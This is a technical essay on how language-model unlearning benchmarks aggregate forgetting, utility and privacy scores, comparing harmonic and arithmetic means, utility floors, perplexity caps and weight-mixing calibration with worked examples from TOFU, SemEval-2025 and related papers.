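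The same thing happens in *MAAT* (Yagnik, Gaur and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to judge what Llama-3.2-3B had forgotten and retained. After fine-tuning on the retain set alone, the model had forgotten 77.4% of the targeted answers and kept 35.2% of the others. After gradient ascent, it had forgotten 57.4% and kept about 54%. The arithmetic mean is slightly higher for retain-set fine-tuning (0.56 against about 0.55), but the harmonic mean is higher for gradient ascent (0.55 against 0.48). With a third method, which subtracts the whole weight change made by fine-tuning, the model forgot 99.8% and kept 0.4%, giving an arithmetic mean of 0.50 and a harmonic mean of 0.008.

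The choice of mean can change a method's rank even in a paper that uses both. Yoon, Jeung and No (2025), in *R-TOFU*, adapted TOFU to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They score utility, forgetting in the answers and forgetting in the reasoning, each with a harmonic mean because low values reduce it sharply. They then combine the three scores with an arithmetic mean. With the 5% forget set, one method trained the model to answer "I don't know" but left its reasoning untouched. It scored 0.645 for utility, 0.772 for forgetting in the answers and 0.004 for forgetting in the reasoning, which still revealed nearly everything. Its arithmetic mean of 0.474 ranked second out of 12, but its harmonic mean would be 0.011, the lowest of all. An arithmetic mean needs a separate safeguard against results like this, such as the minimum utility in the SemEval-2025 unlearning competition,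 although this method's low score was for forgetting rather than utility.

The harmonic mean and the product both give low scores to models that fail badly on one axis, and they rank the four methods in the table above in the same order. The argument that every component must be high is therefore a reason to avoid the arithmetic mean, but not a reason to prefer the harmonic mean's exchange rate of 9 at F = 0.3 and U = 0.9 to the product's rate of 3.

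The claim is also too strong as usually stated, because a good score can still make up for a weak one. Choi and colleagues test whether unlearning improves when the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, treats each weight matrix as a whole. They take the harmonic mean of scores for memorization (their measure of forgetting), privacy and utility. Two of their RMU results for a 1-billion-parameter model with the 5% forget set show the problem.

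| Optimiser used with RMU | Memorization | Privacy | Utility | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW (standard) | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Muon (whole-matrix) | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.63 |

The AdamW version ranks first because its memorization score is much higher, even though its utility of 0.48 is the lowest score in the table.

It's possible to work out how much masking the formula allows. If n scores between 0 and 1 have a harmonic mean of H, the lowest of them is at least

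H / (n − (n − 1)H).

If two scores between 0 and 1 have a harmonic mean of 0.72, the lower one must be at least 0.56. With an arithmetic mean of 0.72, it could be as low as 0.44. For the harmonic mean, this minimum falls as scores are added, to 0.46 with three and 0.22 with nine, the number of scores in TOFU's model utility. A harmonic mean of many tests can therefore be fairly high even when a model nearly fails one of them.

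The composite also doesn't show which axis is weak. On the 3-billion-parameter model with the same forget set, Choi and colleagues report a composite of 0.72 for both RMU with the standard optimiser and NPO with SOAP, another whole-matrix optimiser. RMU scored 0.84 for memorization and 0.69 for privacy, while NPO scored 0.68 and 0.86. Their utility was nearly identical. A company answering deletion requests would probably want the NPO model, but it couldn't tell the two apart by their composite scores.

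Averaging cannot correct a bad measurement. Choi and colleagues found that utility sometimes recovered slightly at very high learning rates, but they warn that this is misleading because the models had started repeating phrases such as "I don't know", which the fluency test hardly penalises. Cong and colleagues report a score of 0.67 for EASE and 0.64 for the retrained model with the 1% forget set. Most of EASE's lead comes from the forgetting score, whose target is zero leakage rather than the retrained model's level.

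The two papers' composite scores aren't comparable with each other either. Both cite OpenUnlearning's protocol and call the result "Agg", but Choi and colleagues include privacy in it and Cong and colleagues don't.

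## How one benchmark's ranking reversed when its composite changed

Leaving privacy out of a composite score can move a method from last place to first. Dorna and colleagues published two rankings of the same eight unlearned models. In the ranking based on memorization, privacy and utility, SimNPO is first and GradDiff is last. In an appendix ranking based only on memorization and utility, GradDiff is first and SimNPO is sixth.

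All eight models started from the same copy of Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned on TOFU. The paper gives a budget of 27 tuning trials per method, although the settings it lists come to 20 for GradDiff and IdkNLL and 24 for SimNPO. Three of the methods are new here:

- IdkNLL trains the model to answer "I don't know" to questions about the forget set.
- IdkDPO trains it to prefer "I don't know" to the original answer.
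- AltPO trains it to prefer plausible false answers, which the model itself generates, to the original answer.

### What the three components measure

Despite its name, the memorization score is higher when less of the knowledge remains. It is the harmonic mean of four leakage measures, each subtracted from 1: extraction strength, exact memorization, the truth ratio and the probability of a reworded correct answer.

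Dorna and colleagues chose these four by testing 12 metrics. They trained 30 models on the forget-set facts and 30 without them, and checked how well each metric distinguished the two groups. They also checked whether a metric's assessment of an unlearned model held after quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits, or after a short round of retraining on the forget set. Extraction strength scored highest overall, at 0.85. The two lowest-scoring metrics they chose scored 0.73, and the next two scored 0.72.

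Utility is the harmonic mean of TOFU's model utility and the fluency of answers about the forget set, both scaled by the original model's scores.

Privacy depends on membership inference, which tries to work out whether a given text was in the training data. Dorna and colleagues generated extra fictitious authors with TOFU's own procedure and kept them out of training. An attack then succeeds if the model treats the forget set differently from these unseen authors. They used four attacks:

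- LOSS uses the model's average prediction loss on the text.
- ZLib divides that loss by the text's compressed length.
- Min-K looks only at the least likely tokens.
- Min-K++ also looks at the least likely tokens, after adjusting each one for how the model spread its predictions at that position.

For each attack, the model gets a score between 0 and 1 for how closely its result matches the retrained model's. The privacy score is the harmonic mean of these four scores.

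A model can therefore lose privacy points by forgetting too little or too much. The original model scores 0.10 because the attacks can detect that it was trained on the forget set. GradDiff scores 0.003, probably because it made the forget-set answers so unlikely that they stand out from text the model has never seen. AltPO, NPO and IdkDPO score 0.06, also below the original model's score. A low privacy score doesn't mean that someone could easily extract the facts from a model, since GradDiff has the best memorization score of all.

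### The two published rankings

The numbers in brackets are ranks among the eight methods.

| Model | Memorization | Privacy | Utility | Three-part score | Two-part score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 (1) | 0.49 (6) |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 (2) | 0.53 (5) |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 (3) | 0.40 (7) |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 (4=) | 0.76 (2) |
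| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 (4=) | 0.14 (8) |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 (4=) | 0.69 (4) |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 (7) | 0.71 (3) |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 (8) | 0.87 (1) |
| Retrained model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.58 as printed |
| Original model | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The retrained model's reported two-part score of 0.58 looks like a mistake. The harmonic mean of 0.31 and 0.99 is 0.47, and someone probably copied 0.58 from the same model's three-part score. With the corrected score, the retrained model, which defines successful unlearning, ranks below six of the methods instead of four.

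The three-part score ranks the retrained model above every method, which is a good reason to prefer this score when unlearning is meant to honour a deletion request. The score isn't an option for hazardous knowledge, where there is usually no retrained model to compare with.

Changing the target for forgetting would also have helped SimNPO, even without a privacy component. If any model at or above the retrained model's 0.31 got full marks for forgetting, SimNPO's two-part score would be 1.00 and GradDiff's 0.88.

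*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) uses the two-part version as its headline score. It takes its components and harmonic means from Dorna and colleagues but leaves privacy out of the total. On the eight models above, that omission would have ranked GradDiff first.

### One component decides each ranking

The next table compares the published rankings with three others calculated from the published component scores. Most of those scores have only two decimal places, so very small differences mean little.

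| Method | Memorization alone (calculated) | Two-part harmonic mean (published) | Privacy alone (calculated) | Three-part harmonic mean (published) | Three-part arithmetic mean (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| AltPO | 2 | 2 | 5= | 4= | 3 |
| IdkDPO | 3 | 3 | 5= | 7 | 5= |
| NPO | 4 | 4 | 5= | 4= | 5= |
| RMU | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| SimNPO | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
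| UNDIAL | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| IdkNLL | 8 | 8 | 4 | 4= | 8 |

Removing utility from either composite would leave the ranking nearly unchanged. The two-part ranking is identical to a ranking on memorization alone, and the three-part ranking is almost the same as a ranking on privacy alone. In the two-part composite, memorization dominates the harmonic mean because it ranges from 0.08 to 0.97 and is usually the lower score, while utility ranges only from 0.61 to 1.00.

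Privacy has this much influence because a harmonic mean can't rise far above its lowest input. With a privacy score of 0.06, AltPO, NPO and IdkDPO could not have scored above 0.16, however well they did on everything else. Their scores are 0.14 or 0.15, so the composite barely separates them. It also gives AltPO, which forgot too much, the same score as IdkNLL, which removed almost nothing.

An arithmetic mean of the same three components gives a very different picture of GradDiff. Its score is

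(0.97 + 0.003 + 0.79) / 3 = 0.59,

which lifts it from last place to second, behind SimNPO at 0.65. This is a realistic alternative. Dorna and colleagues describe their scoring as following the SemEval-2025 unlearning competition, and that competition used an arithmetic mean. A product of the three scores, on the other hand, leaves SimNPO first and GradDiff last. GradDiff's position depends on whether the composite includes privacy and also on how much a near-zero score can hurt.

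GradDiff's position below SimNPO on the three-part harmonic mean looks secure against errors in the privacy scores. To match SimNPO, GradDiff would need a privacy score of about 0.29, roughly 90 times what it got. SimNPO's lead over RMU is much less secure, since the two would tie if RMU's privacy score were 0.51 instead of 0.50.

The four attacks also had the lowest robustness scores of the 12 metrics Dorna and colleagues tested, at 0.48 to 0.57, compared with 0.79 for extraction strength. They were good at distinguishing models that had seen the facts from models that had not (0.81 to 0.93, where 0.5 is guessing), but their results for unlearned models often changed after quantization or retraining. The component that decides the three-part ranking is therefore the one whose results are most likely to change if someone later compresses the model.

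### Dominated methods in the middle of the table

GradDiff, AltPO, NPO and SimNPO are non-dominated when the methods are compared only on memorization and utility. Three of the other four methods each score worse on both measures than some other method. The fourth, IdkDPO, scores worse than AltPO on memorization and ties with it on utility at two decimal places.

The composite still places two of the dominated methods above non-dominated ones:

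- IdkDPO (0.56, 0.95) ranks above NPO (0.52, 0.99), although AltPO (0.63, 0.95) dominates it.
- RMU (0.47, 0.61) ranks above SimNPO (0.32, 1.00), although NPO, AltPO, IdkDPO and GradDiff all dominate it.

IdkDPO and RMU each still rank below the methods that dominate them, but the formula can rank a dominated method above a different frontier method. RMU scores 0.15 higher than SimNPO on memorization and 0.39 lower on utility. The harmonic mean still ranks RMU higher because, at SimNPO's scores, a small gain in memorization raises the mean almost 10 times as much as an equal gain in utility.

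RMU's fifth place is misleading for a reader who cares only about these two measures. That reader has no reason to choose RMU, because NPO forgets more and keeps far more utility. SimNPO, in sixth place, is the right choice for anyone who can't accept any loss of utility.

Adding privacy as a third measure puts RMU on the frontier, because every other method that forgets at least as much scores lower on privacy. IdkDPO, UNDIAL and IdkNLL remain dominated. Dominance also depends on which measures are included, but it doesn't require weighting them.

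### Composites as tuning rules

Before ranking methods by a composite, researchers often use it to choose which setting represents each method in the table. They usually choose the setting with the highest composite.

Dorna and colleagues chose each method's setting by the harmonic mean of memorization and utility, then ranked the chosen models on all three components. The main table may therefore omit the setting where a method scores best on the three components combined.

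An invented method C, with two settings, shows how much this can matter.

| Setting of method C | Memorization | Privacy | Utility | Two-part harmonic mean | Three-part harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.52 | **0.54** |
| Harsh | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.85 | **0.87** | 0.06 |

Tuning on the two-part score selects the harsh setting, so method C scores 0.06 in the three-part ranking and finishes second to last. Its gentle setting would have scored 0.54 and beaten SimNPO. The same may be true of GradDiff. Its published result shows that heavy forgetting ruins its privacy score, but not that every setting does.

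The same mismatch may have helped SimNPO. Its chosen setting already had a utility of 1.00, so the tuning rule could only have replaced it with a setting that forgot more at an acceptable loss of utility, and none of the settings tried did so. If a wider search had found one, the rule would have selected it. That would have moved SimNPO further from the retrained model, probably lowered its privacy score, and possibly dropped it from first place.

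Dorna and colleagues left privacy out of tuning because they prefer to tune on measures that would be available during development. Their privacy scores require a retrained model and a set of unseen texts that closely resembles the forget set, and a developer with a real deletion request would have neither. They also argue that tuning on the forget set is legitimate, unlike tuning on test data in ordinary machine learning, because the aim is to erase that particular data and the developer knows what it is.

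This is a sensible rule for simulating which model a developer would end up with, since someone who tunes GradDiff without being able to measure privacy may well release the over-forgotten model. But the result depends on the tuning rule as well as the method. To measure what each method can achieve on all three components, an experimenter would have to choose settings by the three-part score or publish the results for every setting.

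The argument about the forget set doesn't extend to utility either, because the forget set is the whole target, while a utility test covers only a sample of the abilities the model should keep. Settings chosen for a high score on that sample may do less well on the other abilities.

Koh and colleagues introduced their product of utility loss and forgetting failure for the same purpose, to identify the best configuration. Among settings that raise utility equally, this product selects the one that forgot least.

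Dorna and colleagues write that the choice of settings can significantly affect rankings, and that finding the ideal ranking method and selection rule is "beyond our scope". They also consider it an open question whether the measures used for tuning should be separate from those used for ranking. In slides for NeurIPS, they still name SimNPO as the best method, but they call the ranking "highly variable" and say it depends heavily on tuning. They released the models so that others could try different rules.

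### Selecting and reporting on the same data

*Open-MMUnlearning* (October 2026), a more recent benchmark for models that handle images and text, compares ten unlearning methods. It selects each method's checkpoint by the arithmetic mean of forgetting and utility, then reports both measures on the same data it used for selection. The paper describes the resulting scores as "selection-conditioned" and possibly optimistic, and advises against reading much into small differences.

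The optimism comes from choosing a maximum. Every measured score includes some random error, and the setting with the highest score is more likely than average to have had an error in its favor. The effect grows with the number of settings. If all of a method's settings are equally good and their selection scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.01, the highest of 3 scores will be about 0.008 too high on average, and the highest of 27 about 0.020 too high.

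The smallest searches in *Open-MMUnlearning* tried 3 settings each, for gradient ascent and MANU, which removes selected neurons. The largest tried 27 each, for NPO, RMU, UNDIAL and MIP-Editor, which edits selected chains of neurons. Real settings differ in quality and share some of their errors, so the true effect could be smaller. But the overall scores are close together, with seven of the ten methods between 0.627 and 0.647.

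The overall score is the arithmetic mean of forgetting, utility and robustness, meaning resistance to attempts to recover the forgotten knowledge. As in the text-only benchmark, the researchers used different rules to select the models and to rank them. Here, they left robustness out of the selection to avoid tuning the models against the particular attacks in the test.

| Model | Forgetting | Utility | Robustness | Overall (published) | Harmonic mean (calculated) |
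|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.781 | 0.400 | 0.760 | 0.647 | 0.589 |
| MIP-Editor | 0.717 | 0.451 | 0.773 | 0.647 | 0.612 |
| UNDIAL | 0.722 | 0.454 | 0.745 | 0.640 | 0.609 |
| Retrained model | 0.696 | 0.444 | 0.776 | 0.638 | 0.603 |
| Original model | 0.687 | 0.421 | 0.759 | 0.622 | 0.583 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.774 | 0.066 | 0.881 | 0.574 | 0.171 |

The original model, with no unlearning, has a higher overall score than three of the ten methods. It scores only 0.025 below the joint winners, a gap not much larger than the selection effect in the example. This is partly because the original model already gets a forgetting score of 0.687, which leaves little room on the scale to distinguish a model that has forgotten from one that hasn't.

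Gradient ascent has the highest robustness score because an attacker can't recover much from a model that no longer answers questions. In the arithmetic mean, its gain in robustness over the original model offsets about a third of the utility it lost. Using a harmonic mean instead lowers its composite score to 0.171. The switch also moves GradDiff from joint first to fifth of the ten methods, while MIP-Editor stays first.

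## Setting a minimum utility and comparing forgetting above it

A utility floor is the minimum utility a model must keep for its forgetting to be compared with that of other models. The floor excludes wrecked models, like the one gradient ascent produced in *Open-MMUnlearning*, so evaluators don't have to decide how heavily a formula should penalise them.

The experimenter fixes the utility floor before seeing any results, discards every setting whose utility is below it, and reports each method's best forgetting score among the remaining settings, or no score if none remain.

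In multi-objective optimisation, this approach is called the epsilon-constraint method, which Haimes, Lasdon and Wismer introduced in 1971. It optimises one objective and turns the others into constraints, each with a limit ε. *A tutorial on multiobjective optimization* explains that changing ε gives different points on the Pareto frontier, but that it can be hard to choose a sensible range for ε without knowing where the frontier lies. The method can also return a point when another point is equally good on the optimised objective and better on a constrained one. If two settings tie on forgetting, the experimenter should therefore keep the one with higher utility.

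Here is the procedure applied to invented methods A and B at three floors.

| Floor on U | A's best F | B's best F | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.60 (A1) | 0.75 (B1) | B |
| 0.80 | 0.85 (A2) | 0.80 (B2) | A |
| 0.55 | 0.85 (A2) | 0.97 (B3) | B |

A wins at any floor above 0.60 and up to 0.85. B wins at lower floors and at higher ones up to 0.96, above which neither method has a setting that meets the floor. Someone who chose the floor after seeing these results would in effect be choosing the winner.

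A floor can select frontier points that no weighted arithmetic mean would choose. Suppose A2 had a utility of 0.78 instead of 0.85. It would still be on the frontier, but B1 would beat it at any exchange rate below 1.8 and B3 would beat it at any rate above 1.5, so it could never come first. A floor of 0.75 would select it. *Global dynamic optimization approach to predict activation in metabolic pathways*, a biology study, uses the epsilon-constraint method partly for this reason.

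The drawback is that the comparison ignores how far utility exceeds the floor. At a floor of 0.55, B3 beats A2 because it forgets 0.12 more, even though its utility is 0.25 lower.

### SemEval-2025: an arithmetic mean with a floor

*SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes an unlearning competition held as part of SemEval, an annual series of competitions in language processing. The competition drew more than 100 submissions from 24 teams. The organisers used two OLMo models, with 7 billion and 1 billion parameters, that had memorised invented stories, invented biographies containing details such as phone numbers, and real biographies from Wikipedia. Teams submitted code, which the organisers ran on forget and retain sets that the teams had never seen.

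The final score was the arithmetic mean of three parts:

- The task aggregate is a harmonic mean of 12 scores. They cover text completion and question answering on the forget and retain sets for each of the three kinds of document, with forget-set scores subtracted from 1.
- The membership inference score is 1 − 2 × |AUC − 0.5|. AUC measures how well an attack separates forget-set texts from unseen ones, and 0.5 means guessing.
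- The third part is raw accuracy on MMLU.

For the 7B model, the official leaderboard accepted only entries with an MMLU score above 0.371, which is 75% of the original model's 0.494. This removed the entry with the highest final score in the table below.

| Entry (7B model) | Task aggregate | Membership inference | MMLU | Final score | Above the floor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHA256 | 0.964 | 0.894 | 0.275 | 0.711 | no |
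| AILS-NTUA | 0.827 | 0.847 | 0.443 | 0.706 | yes |
| ZJUKLAB | 0.944 | 0.048 | 0.471 | 0.487 | yes |
| YNU | 0.834 | 0.139 | 0.436 | 0.470 | yes |
| Gradient ascent + drift penalty (baseline) | 0 | 0.916 | 0.269 | 0.395 | no |
| Gradient ascent (baseline) | 0 | 0.912 | 0.269 | 0.394 | no |
| Mr. Snuffleupagus | 0.387 | 0.256 | 0.485 | 0.376 | yes |

AILS-NTUA became the official winner. In *AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, team members Premptis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025) call the discarded entries "trivial solutions". The utility floor also mattered further down the table. In *Mr. Snuffleupagus at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, Dosajh and Sanghi (2025) cross out three of the organisers' baselines for falling below it. Two of those baselines have higher final scores than Dosajh and Sanghi's own fourth-placed entry.

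*SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Agrawal and Huang, 2025) reports that MMLU fell from 0.509 to 0.275, a loss of 46%. (Its figure for the original model is slightly higher than the organisers'.) After correcting for chance, the SHA256 model kept only about a tenth of the original's score, while the AILS-NTUA model kept about 79%.

The final score barely reflected this difference because it used raw MMLU accuracy. A model whose accuracy fell from 0.494 to the chance level of 0.25 would lose only 0.081 from its final score. If the organisers had divided each MMLU score by the original model's, AILS-NTUA would have beaten SHA256 by 0.857 to 0.805 without any floor. A harmonic mean of the three raw parts would also have put AILS-NTUA ahead, by 0.646 to 0.518. The floor therefore partly compensated for poor scaling in the final score.

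The minimum was also looser than it sounds, because an MMLU score of 0.371 is 75% of the original model's raw accuracy but only half of its accuracy above chance.

Ramakrishna and colleagues found that the 7B models' MMLU scores formed two clusters, one on each side of the floor, with most entries above it. They think this suggests that teams deliberately tuned their methods to stop before crossing the floor. That's plausible, since a floor gives teams a reason to do so, but the top five official entries scored between 0.436 and 0.485, so those teams weren't stopping just above it. Methods whose utility collapses suddenly could also leave a gap between the clusters.

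Aiming just above a floor is risky when the final data differ from the practice data. Agrawal and Huang tested four ways of updating the 7B model on the public data, and all four kept MMLU between 0.391 and 0.477. The official run scored much lower, and they suspect this was because its dataset was about twice as large and their method overfitted to it.

### The 1B model had no floor

The organisers set no floor for the 1B model because the original was already close to chance on MMLU. AILS-NTUA won with a final score of 0.688 and an MMLU score of 0.242, slightly worse than guessing. SHA256, which was disqualified on the larger model, came second with a final score of 0.652 and an MMLU score of 0.243. The top five all scored between 0.242 and 0.250 on MMLU, so MMLU hardly affected their order.

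Agrawal and Huang write that their 1B model kept 88% of the original's MMLU accuracy, but that accuracy was no better than chance. A floor at 75% of the original's accuracy wouldn't have helped. They put the original at about 0.27, so the floor would be 0.20, and a model that guessed every answer would pass with about 0.25.

*Forgetting-MarI* (2025) contains a similar case with GPT-2, a small, old model. Gradient ascent with nothing to protect utility got the highest MMLU score of the methods compared, even though the model had become very bad at predicting ordinary Wikipedia text. A utility floor only works on a test where the original model does well and a damaged one does badly.

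### A cap on perplexity

When lower values of a utility measure are better, the floor becomes a cap. *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (Khan, Sarwar and colleagues, 2026) caps perplexity on the retain set at 10. Perplexity is the exponential of the model's average prediction loss per token. A value of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens.

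GraphSU looks for training examples that could help someone reconstruct the forgotten facts and also applies weaker forgetting to those. Leakage is measured by asking about each fact in several ways, such as rewording the question or leaving a blank to fill in, and counting how often the output closely matches the answer in meaning. Most of the experiments use GPT-2 Medium.

They also publish the frontier without any cap. When the task is to remove whole answers from TOFU, it has four points.

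| Method | Leakage (lower is better) | Retain perplexity (lower is better) | Under the cap of 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 99.88% | 1.24 | yes |
| SELU | 92.88% | 1.29 | yes |
| GraphSU | 46.83% | 3.27 | yes |
| GRU | 38.13% | 79.11 | no |

GRU, which adjusts forgetting updates to reduce their conflict with retention, leaks the least overall but has a perplexity of 79. Among the methods within the perplexity cap, GraphSU leaks the least by a wide margin.

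Khan and colleagues call the cap an "operational guardrail", not a universal cutoff, and they check whether the choice of 10 matters. GraphSU has the lowest leakage at every cap from 5 to 50, for whole answers, for everything about one author, and for selected parts of an answer. Based on the published scores for whole answers, GRU would have the lowest leakage only if the cap rose to about 79, and SELU only if it fell below 3.27. This wide range makes the result for whole answers fairly convincing.

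The result for removing everything about one author is more fragile. GraphSU's perplexity there is 4.94, just under the cap of 5. A cap of 4.9 would exclude it, and the best remaining method leaks 96.25%, compared with GraphSU's 54.60%. Khan and colleagues ran each method with a single random seed, so another run might put GraphSU above 5.

A fixed perplexity cap also affects models differently. On Llama-3.2-3B, no method's perplexity went above 1.96, so a cap of 10 excluded nothing. GraphSU had by far the lowest whole-answer leakage on that model (13.33%, with the next lowest at 90.00%), but it also had the highest perplexity, and a cap of 1.5 would have excluded it. Setting the cap relative to the original model's perplexity would make it easier to apply the same rule to both models.

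### CALIBURN's two pass marks

*CALIBURN* (Yang, Zhong et al., 2026) sets a minimum for forgetting as well as utility. A model passes on utility if it loses no more than 15% of the original model's MMLU score. It passes on forgetting if it achieves over 80% of a reference method's reduction. The reference method is RMU for hazardous knowledge and gradient ascent for the Harry Potter books.

Two pass marks sort models into acceptable and unacceptable, and several models or none may pass, whereas a utility floor alone leaves a group of models to rank by forgetting. Yang and colleagues then compare methods by adding the points removed from the forget-set score to the change in MMLU, which is effectively an arithmetic mean.

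The forgetting threshold depends on how aggressively the reference method is applied. On the Harry Potter questions, gradient ascent reduced Llama-3.2-3B's score from 39.99 to zero, so other methods had to reduce it to about 8 or lower. But gradient ascent also reduced MMLU from 60.45 to 24.87, about what guessing would give, so the threshold comes from a model that fails the utility test badly. A retrained model would be a better reference where one exists.

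### Damage that a floor can miss

A model can meet a utility floor on one test and still fail to answer simple questions. ZJUKLAB, the SemEval runner-up, merged a model that had forgotten too much with one that had forgotten too little, and the result kept about 95% of the original's raw MMLU score. But *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the score on 50 common-knowledge questions fell from 0.88 to 0.35. When asked which city the Eiffel Tower is in, the model answered with a string of sixes. The winning team reported a similar fault in its own model, which answered a forget-set question about a birth date with "252525" repeated.

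Perplexity can also miss a loss of utility. In one test of GraphSU, Khan and colleagues used a small local model to extract the facts GraphSU relies on. The unlearned model's perplexity was 9.95, just under the cap, but the word overlap between its answers and the correct ones on the retain set had dropped from 72.6% to 30.3%.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) measures utility more locally, by how often the model gives the same verdict as before on facts close to the forgotten ones. For each run, it selects the last epoch that scores above 0.8, or the highest-scoring epoch if none does. This fallback let in a Llama-3-8B model unlearned with SCRUB that scored 0.145. That model also had the best score of any Llama model in the comparison for forgetting the targeted facts directly (0.959, where 1 is complete). Its MMLU score was 0.638, slightly above the original model's 0.633, so an MMLU floor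 wouldn't have caught the damage either.

The fallback is a mistake if the aim is to compare forgetting at acceptable utility. Leaving the entry blank would be more informative than reporting a high forgetting score from a model that failed the test.

Some methods build the limit into training. *Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (2025) treats retention as a constraint instead of using the usual fixed weight between the forget and retain losses. Someone must still choose the limit, and the finished model needs the same tests as any other.

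### Choosing a floor

A floor can be set to screen out broken models, or it can be set at the level a particular user needs. The SemEval floor and the perplexity cap screen out broken models. For that purpose the exact number isn't very important, as long as it falls in the gap between working models and broken ones. But passing a loose screen isn't evidence that a model is good enough to use.

The utility floor for a model in real use should be based on the job it will do. If a company would stop using its support assistant once fewer than 90% of its answers were correct, then the floor is 90% on a test of support questions, regardless of the model's MMLU score.

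For deletion requests, the utility of a model retrained without the data is a natural minimum, because it shows how much utility would be lost anyway by removing the data. Lee and colleagues used this level to decide when to stop training on MUSE. A smaller model that never saw the forget set is another useful comparison, because there isn't much reason to keep an unlearned model that is worse than the smaller one.

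Even with a well-justified floor, one model can pass and another fail when their utility is nearly equal. In the Harry Potter results of Yang and colleagues, the 15% limit is an MMLU score of 51.4. SimNPO passes with 51.84, and WGA, a form of gradient ascent that weights each token separately, fails with 50.40. Yet WGA has a much lower Harry Potter score (2.09 against 6.87) and beats SimNPO by more than three points on the paper's own overall measure. Few people would reject WGA over 1.4 points on MMLU. Chance also affects which models pass, since MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions give a standard error of about 0.4 points for scores near 50%, and SimNPO cleared the floor by less than 0.5.

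The problem gets worse when an experimenter picks the best of many settings, because the chosen one tends to have barely met the minimum utility. The selected model's utility is worth measuring again on questions that weren't used to select it.

Reporting results at several floors shows how the choice of floor affects the comparison. The next table does this for the Harry Potter results, using only methods that need neither retain data nor specially written replacement answers. SatImp is another method that weights tokens separately.

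| Largest MMLU loss allowed | MMLU floor | Best method | Harry Potter score (lower is better) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54.4 | NPO | 25.21 | 54.79 |
| 15% | 51.4 | CALIBURN | 2.29 | 52.17 |
| 20% | 48.4 | WGA | 2.09 | 50.40 |
| 35% | 39.3 | SatImp | 0.00 | 41.84 |

A different method wins at each of the four floors, and the method Yang and colleagues propose wins at the floor they chose. It loses to WGA by a tiny margin at 20%, and their order reverses on the original, smaller set of MUSE questions. The 10% row is more informative because it shows that a user with a slightly stricter requirement would have to accept far less forgetting from these models.

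Comparing methods at several floors can also show that a result doesn't depend on which floor is chosen. When Yang and colleagues add a drift penalty, which uses retain data, CALIBURN reaches a Harry Potter score of 0.00 with an MMLU score of 59.48. No other method in that comparison forgets as much at any of the four floors, except SatImp, which ties at the 35% floor with much lower utility.

Using several utility floors partly addresses the objection that a single floor is arbitrary, but each floor is still a hard cutoff. One way to avoid a cutoff is to mix each unlearned model with the original until all the mixed models have the same utility.

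The table has only one published setting per method, and adding more floors doesn't make up for the missing settings. NPO's win at 10% therefore doesn't mean that CALIBURN can't do better there. When Yang and colleagues trained CALIBURN on 132 short question-answer pairs instead of the full books, it scored 0.74 on the Harry Potter questions and kept an MMLU score of 59.10. Comparing methods fairly at several floors requires running each one at a range of settings, which is close to a full sweep.

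## Adjusting finished models to equal utility before comparing

Calibration avoids a hard cutoff by adjusting every model until their utility is about equal, then comparing how much each one has forgotten. Wang and colleagues call their version "unlearning with control". It works on finished models, so nobody has to repeat the unlearning:

1. Measure the original model's score on the retain set, and choose the fraction of it, τ, that every model must keep.
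2. Mix the weights of the original and unlearned models. Each weight in the mix is (1 − α) × the original weight + α × the unlearned weight, so α = 0 gives the original model and α = 1 the unlearned one.
3. Find the largest α at which the mix still keeps the fraction τ of the original retain score.
4. Compare the mixed models by how much of the forget set they still know.

Step 3 uses a binary search. It starts at α = 0.5, moves up if the mix keeps enough utility and down if it doesn't, and halves the remaining range each time. Ten tries narrow the range for α to about 0.001. The search relies on the retain score falling steadily as α rises, which was roughly true in Wang and colleagues' tests.

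In the invented example, a utility floor of 0.80 discards B3, which has a forgetting score of 0.97 but a utility of only 0.60. Calibration instead mixes B3 with the original model until the mix reaches a utility of 0.80. If forgetting and utility changed in proportion, the mix would have a forgetting score of about 0.49, well below A2's. But real mixes can forget much more than this at the same utility, so the calibrated B3 might still score higher than A2.

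### Extraction strength and the case for mixing

The extraction strength that Wang and colleagues use for both measurements has a simple formula. Suppose an answer has n tokens, and the model needs to see at least the first k of them before it can produce the rest exactly. The extraction strength is then

1 − k/n.

A model that can finish a 20-token answer after seeing 5 tokens scores 0.75, and one that needs 18 tokens scores 0.10. The average over many answers should be low on the forget set and high on the retain set.

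They chose extraction strength after testing five candidate metrics, including perplexity and word overlap, against four kinds of interference: jailbreak prompts, reading answers out of the model's middle layers, a round of retraining on the forget set, and random changes to 5% of the tokens. A good metric's scores after the interference should correlate closely with its scores before. Extraction strength was the most reliable overall, mainly because it had the closest correlation under retraining and middle-layer reading. They left out metrics that need a retrained model because such a model is hard to obtain.

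Retuning the methods until they all reached the same utility would also make the models comparable. Wang and colleagues reject this because small changes in settings had large effects, and even intensive tuning often failed to reach the utility they wanted. Retuning also works differently for each method and requires a new unlearning run for every attempt.

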